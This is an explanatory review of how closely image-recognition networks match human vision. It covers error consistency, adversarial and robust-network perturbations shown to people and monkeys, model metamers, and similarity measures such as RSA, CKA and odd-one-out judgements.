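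In their reanalysis of the 2021 data, people were still clearly more consistent with one another than with any network. The ranking of the networks was much less certain, because each network's interval overlapped with those of the networks ranked next to it. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that also uses these data, any of the top ten networks except the leader could have been second. Small differences between networks in the table above therefore mean little.

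### Recent models

Newer networks have caught up with people in accuracy on some kinds of picture. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes and compared their answers with those of ten people from an earlier study. The people were 72% accurate, and their average error consistency with one another was 0.489. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of these were at least as consistent with people's errors as people were with one another's: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.493).

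Later models were not reliably more human-like. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.389 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.319, while a small version of CLIP from 2021 scored 0.453. With only 80 images, chance may account for some of these differences. It may also have put the top four models above the human average, although Athreya and Malladi claim only that the best model equals people. Kappas between individual pairs of people ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, so "human level" is an average that some pairs fall below.

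Silhouettes were among the five kinds of image on which networks were already approaching people in 2021. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found error consistencies between 0.15 and 0.45 on *LAION-C*, a set of new distortions meant to be unfamiliar even to networks trained on images from across the web. They called the remaining differences "still quite large".

Kul and Wills (2026), in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, report much higher figures for photographs of household objects. Kappa between people was 0.79 when they saw each picture for 50 milliseconds and 0.88 at 200 milliseconds. An image-text model called CoCa came closest to people. But Kul and Wills seem to have applied kappa to the labels themselves, so two correct answers count as a match. People were 92% accurate at 200 milliseconds, which with ten labels would give a kappa of about 0.83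 even if their errors were unrelated. Kul and Wills warn that high accuracy can raise agreement without making the errors similar.

The gap has narrowed a good deal since 2020 but has not closed. A few recent models make mistakes on the same silhouettes as people, about as consistently as people do with one another. Across all 17 sets of altered images, the best network still falls short of that consistency, even with blurred input and a filter fitted to people's answers.

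### Hard pictures are hard for everyone

Two observers can fail on the same picture simply because it is hard to recognize. Suppose everyone correctly names half of a set of images, which are clear, and any observer has a 40% chance of correctly naming each of the others. Two observers whose answers are otherwise independent will each be 70% accurate. The overlap expected from their accuracy alone is 0.58, but their actual overlap is 1 on the clear images and 0.52 on the rest, or 0.76 overall. Kappa is then 0.18 / 0.42, or 0.43, the same as between people on the 17 sets.

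Athreya and Malladi make the same point algebraically. Kappa is twice the covariance between the two observers' results, divided by one minus the expected overlap. The covariance is positive whenever both tend to succeed on the same images, whatever the reason. The 2021 benchmark calculates kappa separately for each type and strength of distortion. This prevents the difference in difficulty between heavy and light noise from raising kappa, but differences in difficulty between photographs with the same distortion can still raise it.

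*How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) shows how much of this difficulty people and networks share. The researchers flashed 4,771 photographs for between 17 milliseconds and ten seconds and collected 200,382 judgments. They measured each photograph's minimum viewing time, the shortest flash after which at least half of the participants could pick the object's name from a list of 50. The photographs that needed longer tended to show unusual examples of an object, poor lighting or something blocking the view.

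These photographs were also harder for a ResNet-50. The network learned to classify them later in training, its prediction settled in later layers, and a smaller perturbation was enough to change its label. This could happen even if the network didn't use the same features as people, because a chair half hidden behind a curtain gives any observer less information. The three measures also did not account for most of human difficulty. Together they correctly sorted only 47.7% of photographs into short, medium and long viewing times.

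Extra viewing time also helped people in a way that has no clear equivalent in most networks. In the laboratory, people who could look for ten seconds named nearly everything correctly, including the hardest photographs, on which most networks did far worse. The human errors in the 2020 and 2021 studies came from images flashed for a fifth of a second. A network that reproduces those errors is making the mistakes people make at a glance, many of which they would correct with a longer look.

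Difficulty must depend partly on the observer, though, or every pair of observers would be equally consistent. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, sorted small photographs by how hard people found them and then by how hard networks did. Photographs that were hard for people were also hard for networks. But when the photographs were sorted from hardest to easiest for networks, people's accuracy rose only about a tenth as steeply as the networks' did. Networks seem to struggle with the pictures that people find hard and also with others that people find no harder than usual. Some of the people were probably careless, which would also have weakened the link between their accuracy and the networks' difficulty.

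Someone who predicts a network's errors from their own sense of difficulty will tend to miss the errors that are peculiar to networks.

### The same wrong answer

Error consistency records only whether each answer was right. If a person mistakes the silhouette of a car for a boat and a network labels it "oven", the two answers count as a match, just as they would if both were "boat". Yet the specific wrong answer is often a better clue to what an observer made of the picture. Answering "boat" suggests that the person noticed a long, low outline, while "oven" gives no sign that the network did.

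Liu and colleagues compared the errors in three sets of human labels with those of 13 networks on photographs in ten categories. The networks had learned from the human labels and were more accurate than the people who supplied them. When two networks both mislabeled a photograph, they usually chose the same wrong label. Two people who both erred agreed less often, and a person and a network agreed least often. The pattern held when the networks were trained on labels from different people or had different designs. Learning from people's labels, including the mistaken ones, was evidently not enough to make networks err as people do.

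The recent silhouette data give slight evidence of a closer match between a model's mistakes and people's. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct label for 62 of the 80 images and people's most common answer for 65. These counts can differ only because of images where the most common human answer was wrong. Among those images, the model repeated the common mistake on three more than it labeled correctly. Athreya and Malladi chose agreement with people's most common answer as their main measure of likeness to people because a model can't raise it by correctly labeling images that most people get wrong.

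### Inputs that make models disagree

Networks often give the same labels to most pictures, and those pictures can't show which network is more like a person. If two networks give the same label to 950 of 1,000 photographs, only the other 50 can distinguish them, and an experimenter may have to pay people to look at all 1,000. In *Controversial stimuli* (2019), Golan and colleagues propose making inputs on which the models disagree. A program might alter an image of a digit until one network confidently labels it 3 and another confidently labels it 7. People then say which digit it is. They can't agree with both networks, so every answer is evidence against at least one of them. An answer of "7" counts against the first network, and "5" counts against both.

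A controversial image, which two networks classify differently, is always an adversarial example for at least one of them if people's answer is the standard. The reverse isn't true, because a perturbed image often misleads both networks in the same way. The researchers don't need to know the right answer while creating the image, since they only have to make the two networks disagree.

This method avoids both weaknesses of error consistency. It takes into account which answer people give, not only whether it is right. A picture that is simply of poor quality is also unlikely to favour either network, because both networks are confident about it, while people would be unsure and their answers would be scattered.

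In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022), Golan and colleagues applied the idea to text. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so two models can rank a pair of sentences in opposite orders. The researchers found such pairs in existing text, or made them by altering natural sentences step by step, and asked people which sentence was more probable. People's choices distinguished between models that had otherwise seemed equally close to human judgment.

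Comparing networks by how well they match people's judgments shows only which of the tested networks matches best. One network can match better because another has an odd flaw, even if both remain far from people. If people consistently agree with one network about where 3s end and 7s begin, its boundary between the two digits is closer to theirs, but that boundary may still depend on strokes that people never notice.

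## What do people see in images computed from a network?

People who guess a network's label can study the picture for clues and reason about how a machine might go wrong. An experimenter can prevent this by using the network's weights to alter a photograph so faintly that nobody could reason from the change. If the change still pushes people towards the network's answer, they probably respond to some of the same features as the network. If it has no effect on them, the network is using something that they miss.

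### How a program computes a targeted perturbation

The panda's perturbation shifts every number in the image once, in the direction that raises the network's error. A targeted perturbation moves the image in many small steps towards a label the experimenter has chosen. Suppose the photograph shows an omelette and the target is "cat". The program keeps the network's weights fixed and calculates how a slight change to each number in the image would affect the probability the network assigns to "cat". It changes every number a little in the direction that raises this probability, then repeats the process with the new image. If a number moves further than a limit ε from its original value, the program brings it back to the limit.

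With *x* for the original image and δ for the perturbation, the program tries to minimise

*J*(δ) = −log P("cat" | *x* + δ), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε,

by repeating the step δ ← clip(δ − α · sign(∇*J*)). Here α is the step size and "clip" enforces the limit. This is gradient descent, the same method that trains networks, except that the image changes and the weights don't.

Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 2 allows each value to change by less than 1% of the range, and a limit of 32 allows about an eighth. Some researchers instead limit the overall size of the perturbation, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The program can then change a few places a lot and leave the rest unchanged. In an image with 150,528 values, changing every value by 2 levels gives an overall size of about 3, by 16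 levels about 24, and by 32 levels about 49.

The method needs the network's weights, so nobody can apply it to a human brain. But a perturbation that misleads one network often misleads others, especially if it was computed from several networks at once. Experimenters can therefore treat a person as one more network whose weights they don't know.

### Pictures shown for a fifteenth of a second

Elsayed and colleagues used ten networks to compute perturbations. Each network received its pictures through a simulated retina, which blurs a picture more towards its edges, as the eye does. This kept the perturbations from relying on details that people's eyes would lose. The pictures came in three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. Each pixel could change by at most 32 levels, enough for people to notice the perturbation on a screen but generally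 not enough to change what an unhurried viewer would call the picture. The perturbations misled two other networks between 57% and 89% of the time.

Thirty-eight people then saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast patterns that interrupted further processing, and pressed one of two buttons. At this speed people make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a slight influence can show up in their error rate. The brain also has less time to send feedback from later to earlier stages of vision, and these networks have no such feedback.

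A perturbation might cause errors just by spoiling the picture. To check this, the researchers turned some perturbations upside down before adding them. Flipping keeps the amount and texture of the noise but breaks its fit with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the two further networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more errors with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones, and Veerabadran and colleagues later published a 95% interval of four to nine percentage points for the difference. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables but borderline for spiders and snakes, where 16 of 24 people did worse with the upright perturbations.

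Flipping is an imperfect control, because an upright perturbation may cover a dog's ears while the flipped one lands on the grass. The study's most informative condition avoids this problem by making both answers wrong. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". The picture contains neither animal, so the perturbation cannot sway the choice by covering an animal's features. With a slightly larger limit of 40 levels, people chose the target more than half the time in all three pairs. The bias was significant in their quicker answers but not in their slowest ones.

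People with unlimited time generally named the pictures correctly. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback in the brain may protect people who have time to look, or that such people may be vulnerable to other perturbations that these networks can't be used to find.

Veerabadran and colleagues report the same error rates as the first experiment in their paper, so the two accounts describe a single experiment. They added a test in which 50 people could look at pictures of cats and dogs for as long as they liked. The error rate was 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. The researchers accept that some of the original effect may therefore come from hidden details.

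### Unlimited viewing

In their next three experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Both versions stayed on the screen until the person chose. People could not choose based on the subject of the photograph, because it was the same in both. The perturbations came from six networks, with limits from 2 to 16 levels. Nearly 400 people took part in each experiment.

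| Experiment | The two versions | Strength | Weakness | Choices in the predicted direction (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat altered to look more like a cat to the networks, and the same cat altered to look less like one | The question is natural | The alteration might work by sharpening or blurring the picture | 53–55% |
| 3 | Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object with a mirror image of that perturbation | The two perturbations have the same size and statistics | The first version looks more distorted | 55–57% |
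| 4 | Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object altered towards "truck" | The same pair can serve for two opposite questions | The question is odd when neither picture shows a cat | 55–57% |

The fourth experiment is the most convincing because people's choices changed with the question. Someone who just preferred the sharper or more distorted picture would choose the same version whether asked about cats or trucks, and would match the prediction half the time. Each of the three experiments used four target categories or pairs of categories, and the bias was above chance in all twelve cases.

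The effect on people was also small. At the lowest limit, 2 levels, people in the fourth experiment chose the predicted version 52% of the time, while a network that had not been used to create the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. If the perturbation determined some choices and the rest were random, it determined about 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's. The researchers think inattention explains only a minor part of this gap. How strongly an image swayed networks not used to create the perturbations was also only weakly correlated with how strongly it swayed people, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.29.

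The researchers then compared perturbations from two kinds of network. Convolutional networks, such as AlexNet and ResNet-50, apply small filters across the image. Self-attention networks, which include vision transformers, can relate distant parts of the image directly. People saw two pictures, one altered by each kind of network towards the same category, and chose the self-attention version about 60% to 63% of the time. The self-attention perturbations tended to follow the edges of objects, and people were somewhat more likely to choose a picture whose perturbation had stronger edges.

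This could mean that self-attention networks represent images more as people do. But both versions had the same target, so the researchers could not reverse the question as they had in the fourth experiment. People may have preferred whichever picture had more visible structure, whatever category they had in mind. When the researchers tested the two kinds of network separately with the fourth experiment's design, agreement was 52.5% for self-attention and 51.5% for convolution, a difference that was not statistically significant.

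Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. Networks of both designs influenced people, so the effect cannot depend mainly on how closely a network resembles the anatomy of the visual cortex. Sensitivity to the same patterns is a common-cause explanation, so it does not imply a shared representation.

### Features that robust training removes

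The 85.3% shows that the perturbations contain a strong signal for networks, but most of that signal has no effect on people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes it to non-robust features, which are predictive but fragile patterns. Dujmović and colleagues blame these patterns for people's failure on static.

Suppose the task is to tell dogs from cats, and the label *y* is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature is any number *f*(*x*) calculated from an image *x*. It is useful if *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero on average. A useful feature is non-robust if that average falls to zero or below when each image is given the perturbation, among those within the allowed limit, that lowers *y* · *f*(*x*) the most.

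For example, suppose two features both average +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. One adds up 10,000 image values, each with a weight of 0.01, and the other adds up ten values, each with a weight of 1. If every value shifts by 0.02 (about five levels out of 255) in the direction that lowers a dog's score, the first feature changes by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, and the score falls from +1 to −1. The second changes by only 10 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.2, and the score falls to +0.8.

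Robust training makes a network rely less on the first kind of feature. Before each adjustment of the weights, a program computes the most damaging perturbation of each training photograph within a limit. It then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the perturbed photograph its original label. In symbols, training looks for weights θ that minimise the average of

max over allowed δ of *J*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*),

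where *J* is the network's error. In the example, the first feature now points to the wrong label, so relying on it increases the error and training reduces its weight. The second still points to the right label and survives. To change a robust network's answer, a perturbation therefore has to alter features that are harder to reverse, and people are more likely to notice those.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some perturbations exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights instead of non-robust features in the data. It calls these adversarial bugs. There would be little reason to expect a bug in one network to affect another network, let alone a person. This helps explain why experimenters compute perturbations from many networks at once. In an informal trial by Elsayed and colleagues, an image of a cat altered towards "dog" looked less like a dog when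 they computed the perturbation from fewer networks.

Averaging perturbations over many networks can even make the result recognisable by itself. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) averaged the perturbations from 270 networks for each of 200 photographs from 20 categories. People saw only the averaged perturbation, with its contrast adjusted, and named the category of the original photograph 80.7% of the time, against 5% by chance. The perturbations were meant to cause any error, so there was no target category to identify. Many of the perturbations contained a negative of the original object, such as the outline of a shark, which lowered the object's contrast when added to the photograph.

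The recognisable part of the perturbation also caused much of the drop in accuracy. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the original photographs correctly. When Menn and colleagues added only the part of the perturbation inside the object's outline, accuracy fell to between 32% and 37%. Adding only the part outside the outline lowered it to between 61% and 69%. A perturbation that looks like noise can evidently contain visible shapes too, although Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to people.

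### Robust networks change what people report

If robust training removes the features that people miss, perturbations computed from a robust network should affect people much more than those from a standard one. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this with one standard ResNet-50 and three robustly trained versions. They limited the overall size of each perturbation. They showed 119 people photographs of animals for 200 milliseconds each and had them choose among nine categories, such as "dog", "bird" and "crab".

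At an overall size of 30, perturbations from a robust network stopped people from giving the original category about 90% of the time. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from the standard network hardly affected people. Mixing in part of a real photograph of the target animal, up to the same limit, did not work either, so the robust network's changes were much more efficient.

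The result also held for images that did not start from the original collection of photographs. When the starting pictures came from the internet and social media, people chose the target 55% of the time. This rose to 70% when the images started from random noise, although for some categories they were often unconvincing. Images computed from the robust network could also combine features of two animals, and people's answers tended to divide between the two.

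A perturbation of size 30 is small compared with the difference between two natural photographs, which is typically about 130, but it is not faint. Random noise begins to interfere with people's recognition at about this size. Most perturbations in studies of attacks are of size 3 or less, according to Gaziv and colleagues. A perturbation of size 30 changes each colour value by about 20 levels out of 255 on average, which is more than any perturbation in the experiments where Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of a photograph.

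The perturbations from the robust and standard networks had the same size limit, so size does not explain the difference in their effects. The standard network's lack of effect is compatible with the small bias that Veerabadran and colleagues found, because their test was far more sensitive. They used six networks at once and asked participants to compare two versions of the same photograph, so recognizing the original object could not settle the answer. A person who sees one photograph of a dog and has nine options will normally choose "dog", even if a perturbation makes it very slightly more like a bird.

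People may not have been making mistakes when they changed their answers. If a program gives a dog a beak and feathers, "bird" is a reasonable description, especially for someone who cannot answer "a dog with a beak". The effect was much the same whether people saw the picture for 100 or 800 milliseconds, which fits this explanation better than the idea that they misread it at a glance. Either way, researchers could work out from the network's weights alone which changes would make a picture look like a bird to people. Unlike people's modest success with fooling images, this is strong evidence that people and the network use some of the same features.

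The match was still incomplete, as people generally needed perturbations about twice as large as another robust network did for the same disruption. Training with larger perturbations did not always help, since the version trained with size 3 influenced people more efficiently than the version trained with size 10. Gaziv and colleagues also do not claim that robust training resembles how people become robust.

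### Digits that divide people

The experiments above treat people as a group, but people differ in where they place the boundary between two categories. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated images of handwritten digits that lie on the boundary between two labels. One network assigned some of these images equal probabilities of being, say, a "3" or a "7". Two networks classified others differently, one as "3" and the other as "7", like the controversial images that Golan and colleagues had proposed for comparing networks. They used a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, to keep the digits looking like handwriting.

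After exclusions, the researchers had 116,715 answers from 246 people about 19,943 digits. People disagreed about more than half of the digits. For nearly 80% of them, at least four-fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits, though often nearly everyone chose the same one. These results are partly due to the diffusion model, since a shape halfway between a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 7 is ambiguous to anyone who reads digits, however they represent them.

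The networks were initially poor at predicting which of these digits would divide people. The correlation between the uncertainty of one network, VGG, and people's disagreement was only 0.08, but it rose to 0.74 after the researchers trained the network further on people's answers. The first correlation may have been low partly because the program had placed all the images near some network's boundary. But it also shows that a network can find images that people tend to be unsure about without predicting which of them people will disagree about most.

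Further training a network on one person's answers improved its predictions for that person in 241 of 246 cases. Wei and colleagues then brought 18 new people into the laboratory and trained a separate network to imitate each of them. For each of 18 pairs of people, they made about 180 digits that the two people's networks classified differently. The two people gave the two intended answers, one each, about three percentage points more often with these digits than with the earlier ones. When a pair split this way, each person's answer matched their own network's prediction about 12 percentage points more often than with the earlier digits.

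These gains are modest, but they show that some disagreements between people are stable enough for a network to learn and use. Two people can draw the boundary between 3 and 7 differently, so a slight difference from the average person doesn't show that a network lacks the human concept of a digit.

### Changing activity in a monkey's visual cortex

People's answers give only indirect evidence about what a perturbation does inside the visual system. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects, in three macaques. On the first day, they measured how about ten sites, each containing several neurons, responded to natural photographs. Overnight, they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to these responses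 and used it to compute perturbations of new photographs that should raise the activity of chosen sites and leave the others unchanged. On the second day, they showed the monkeys the perturbed photographs.

One site normally produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second, depending on the photograph, but averaged 514 with perturbed photographs. In tests with more complicated patterns of activity, the average shift in the intended direction was 2.7 standard deviations, about 2.6 times the size of the unintended shifts. A site's normal range covers about four standard deviations. The network correctly predicted which patterns would be easier to produce, but it overestimated the size of the effects.

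Some of this success came from fitting the network to each monkey's responses to more than 10,000 photographs, so it doesn't show that the network and the cortex had the same representation before the fitting. The perturbations were also nearly invisible, and the researchers did not test whether they changed what the monkeys perceived. The researchers suggest that many states of the inferior temporal cortex may correspond to much the same percept. If so, a network could predict and control activity in this region without predicting what a person or monkey would report.

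### Images that a network represents alike

All of these experiments look for changes that affect both people and networks. The opposite test looks for changes that don't affect a network and checks whether they affect people. In research on colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look identical. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for networks, called model metamers.

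To make a metamer, a program feeds a natural photograph to the network and records the activations at one stage. It then uses gradient descent to change an image of random noise until it produces almost the same activations, with no other constraint on the image. In a network without feedback, later stages receive only what earlier stages pass on, so the two images also match at every later stage and get the same label. The researchers accepted a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than those of two random photographs match each other, and if the network gave it the original label.

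Feather and colleagues asked people which of 16 categories each image belonged to, so the metamer did not have to look identical to the photograph. People can tell two photographs of dogs apart while recognising a dog in both, and a network that only classifies objects might reasonably discard such differences. If the network discards only what people can ignore when naming objects, people should still recognise the dog in a metamer of a dog photograph.

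People could usually recognise metamers from early stages, which look much like the original photographs. With metamers from the last stages of ten standard networks, recognition fell close to chance, about 6%, and many of the images looked like noise. Late-stage metamers from two networks that recognise spoken words also sounded like noise, and people could rarely pick out the word.

The researchers ruled out some obvious explanations. Metamers from the final stages of networks trained without category labels were equally unrecognisable. Training on pictures with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not make the metamers easier to recognise either. Requiring the metamers to be smooth did, but they were still much harder to recognise than natural photographs.

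Robust training made metamers consistently easier to recognise, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. But people still failed to recognise many metamers from the late stages of robust networks, even with only 16 options to choose from. Among 25 robustly trained networks, those that best withstood attacks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, yet people recognised the metamers of one much more easily than those of the other.

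Other networks had trouble with the metamers too. They could usually recognise the metamers from a given stage of a network if people could, but generally not otherwise. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network is insensitive to differences that both people and other networks are sensitive to. This is another reason to doubt that a network's errors must reflect something common to all image classifiers.

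Perhaps people have such peculiarities too, and each person has metamers that look like noise to everyone else. Nobody could have found them, because nobody can read out all the activity in a human brain. Feather and colleagues reply that changes in training and design greatly reduced the peculiarities of networks, so a system can recognise objects without having them to the same degree. That weakens the objection but doesn't refute it. *MAME*, a newer method, uses people's responses to guide the search for metamers, which may eventually allow a more direct comparison.

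Passing the test also doesn't show that a network recognises objects as people do. A program that merely copied its input would pass, because its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself, but it would recognise nothing. Failing the test shows that a network's features alone are not enough to explain how people recognise the objects, though the brain may still have those features.

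### How people can share a network's sensitivities but not its blind spots

Changes computed from a robust network can make people see a bird, yet robust networks respond to some images as they do to a photograph of a dog when people see no dog. A simplified example shows how both can be true. Suppose three numbers describe an image: *s* for the outline of the object, *t* for the arrangement of its parts, and *n* for a faint pattern spread across the pixels. People score how doglike the image is as *s* + *t*, while a standard network computes the score as *s* + 50*n* and a robust network as *s* alone. A photograph of a dog has *s* = 5, *t* = 5 and *n* = 0, so people give it a score of 10.

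Someone wants to lower each network's score with a perturbation of overall size 1. For the standard network, the most efficient change is almost entirely in *n*. It lowers the network's score by 50 but *s* by only 0.02, so people's score falls from 10 to 9.98. An effect this small would show up only over many forced choices, as it did in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments. For the robust network, the perturbation has to lower *s* by 1, so people's score falls to 9, which corresponds to the much larger effect that Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found.

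But the robust network ignores *t*. An image with *s* = 5 and *t* = −5 is a metamer of the dog for this network, but people give it a score of 0 because they also use *t*. Robust training removed the network's reliance on *n*, which people don't use, but didn't make it use *t*. A network can therefore respond to some of the same changes as people and still ignore others that are essential to them.

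In real networks, far more changes to an image leave the activations the same than the example suggests. AlexNet reduces about 155,000 numbers to 4,096 activations before its final step. These activations respond almost in proportion to very small changes, so the image must be able to change in at least 150,000 independent directions without affecting them. People also miss an enormous number of changes, but not necessarily the same ones. A metamer can differ from the original in all the directions that don't affect the network at once, whereas a targeted perturbation follows one path that affects it strongly.

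*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) similarly reverses the usual attack by looking for large changes that leave a network's label the same. The paper calls it an open question whether robustness to small perturbations also protects a network from this kind of failure. Metamers already provide part of the answer, because they can differ greatly from the original photograph and still get the same label. Feather and colleagues' results suggest that robust training helps, but that the degree of robustness is a poor guide to how much it helps.

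*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the set of images that a network assigns to a category with the set that people would accept. The images in the network's set can vary in far more independent ways. This would explain why, in a standard network, every image lies close to one that the network assigns to any other category. Even highly robust networks have sets that are much too large, and the most robust begin to approach the human range only for some categories. Such a network might label every bird correctly, and respond as people do when a program adds a beak to a dog, while also classifying as birds a vast number of images in which nobody would see one.

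## How similar are human and network representations when measured directly?

For one photograph, a network may produce 4,096 activations and a brain scanner several hundred measurements. Researchers can't compare the two lists number by number, because no unit in the network corresponds to a particular spot in the brain. So they compare how each system arranges a set of items, by working out which ones it places close together and which far apart. These comparisons are the most direct evidence on the third of the four claims, that people and networks arrange items alike.

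### Three measures of similarity

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems, such as a person and a network. For each system, the researcher measures how dissimilar the two items are in every pair from a set, and then correlates the two sets of dissimilarities. Suppose the items are pictures of a lizard, a dog, a fern and a truck. A person rates the dissimilarity of each pair from 0 to 10. For the network, the dissimilarity is one minus the correlation between its activations for the two pictures.

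| Pair | Person | Person's rank | Network | Network's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard and dog | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Lizard and fern | 5 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Dog and fern | 6 | 3 | 0.7 | 5 |
| Dog and truck | 7 | 4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Lizard and truck | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Fern and truck | 9 | 6 | 0.8 | 6 |

The person puts the lizard closest to the dog, since both are animals, while the network puts it closest to the fern, perhaps because both are green. The usual score is the Spearman rank correlation, 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of pairs and *d* is the difference between the two ranks of a pair. The squared differences add up to 14, so the score is 1 − 84/210 = 0.6. A score of 1 means that both systems put the pairs in the same order.

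This score depends only on the order of the distances, so it would still be 0.6 if the network's distance between lizard and fern were 0.01 instead of 0.2. The score also leaves out why two items are close. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) add in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that researchers have to choose a distance measure and a type of correlation, and that the choice of distance measure can affect the conclusion.

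Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) works from the activations without ranking anything. The researcher puts one system's activations in a table *X*, with a row for each item and a column for each unit, and centres it by subtracting each column's average from that column's entries. *Y* is the same kind of table for the other system. Then

CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖ ‖ stands for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The top of the fraction measures how far the units of one system rise and fall together with those of the other, and the bottom keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose each system has a single unit. For the lizard, the dog and the truck, the units' activations are 1, 0 and −1 in one system and 1, 1 and −2 in the other. *X*ᵀ*Y* is then 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, *X*ᵀ*X* is 2 and *Y*ᵀ*Y* is 6, so CKA is 9/12, or 0.75.

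CKA does not depend on what any single unit does, since rotating the same information into a different set of units leaves the score unchanged. But it weights strong features heavily. A unit that varies ten times as much as another counts a hundred times as much in *X*ᵀ*X*, so a few such units can largely determine the score.

In the odd-one-out task, people see three pictures and pick the one that differs most from the other two. For a network, a program finds the two pictures with the most similar activations and picks the third. The score is the share of triplets on which the two picks match, and guessing would give one in three. The score depends only on which pair in each triplet is closest. In the example, given the lizard, the dog and the fern, the person picks the fern and the network picks the dog. The two would agree on only one of the four possible triplets, despite their rank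 correlation of 0.6.

### Where the human data come from

The largest set of human odd-one-out answers uses THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 everyday objects. According to *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), the set contains 4.70 million answers from 12,340 people. That is less than half a percent of the roughly one billion possible triplets, so researchers fill in the rest with a statistical model. The model scores each object on several dozen dimensions, such as roundness or how closely it is related to food, and adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices. The similarity of two objects is then the probability that people would keep them together, averaged over every possible third object.

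People often disagree about triplets such as "knife", "table" and "candelabra". From repeated answers to 1,000 triplets, researchers estimated that even a perfect model could match individual answers only 67.2% of the time. A network that scores 60% is therefore almost four-fifths of the way from chance to the best possible score. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* also notes that random triplets mostly test broad categories. They might include a dog, a spanner and a cake, but rarely three breeds of dog.

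In another task, people drag pictures around a screen, placing them closer together the more similar they seem. Researchers can also record brain activity with a scanner or electrodes instead of asking for judgments. Each picture produces a pattern of activity across many recording sites, and the difference between two patterns replaces the rating in the table.

### Training matters more than size

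Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, tested a wide range of image networks and found almost no relationship between how accurately a network classifies images and how closely its arrangement of them matches people's. The correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and agreement with people's odd-one-out choices was 0.099. Adding layers or units didn't increase agreement either. Agreement varied considerably among copies of ResNet-50 trained with different objectives, but varied little among networks of different designs trained with the same objective.

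How well networks matched people depended partly on the training objective, which is the quantity that training is meant to improve. Some networks learn without labels by making their representations of two altered versions of the same photograph more similar. These networks matched people better if they were also trained to make their representations of different photographs less similar. The training data also mattered. After an adjustment described below, networks trained on images with text, and one trained on a very large private collection of photographs, matched people better than networks trained on ImageNet.

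The researchers then tested how much of the mismatch arose only because networks and people weight the same information differently. They transformed each network's representation linearly, which can stretch, shrink or mix its directions but can't add information. They fitted the transformation to some of the THINGS answers and tested it on objects left out of the fitting. Agreement rose substantially, and it also rose on two sets of human data from the arrangement task, which were not used in the fitting. The networks must therefore have encoded much of the information people use, but weighted it differently.

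Even so, the best networks levelled off at between 60% and 61.5%, while a model built directly from people's answers reached 64%. The image–text networks scored much alike although they had learned from between 400 million and 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that more images alone would close the gap. The networks captured the similarities among foods and among animals well, but those among royal or sports-related objects poorly, especially if they had learned only from ImageNet.

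### Teaching a network the human arrangement

If networks already contain much of the information, retraining might organise it more as people do. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tried this with several image networks in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025). The THINGS answers cover too few pictures, so they first fitted a "teacher" network to those answers. They then used the teacher to generate similarity judgements for a huge number of new triplets of ImageNet photographs, and trained the other networks to reproduce them. They also penalised large changes to a network's weights, to preserve the fine distinctions it had already learned.

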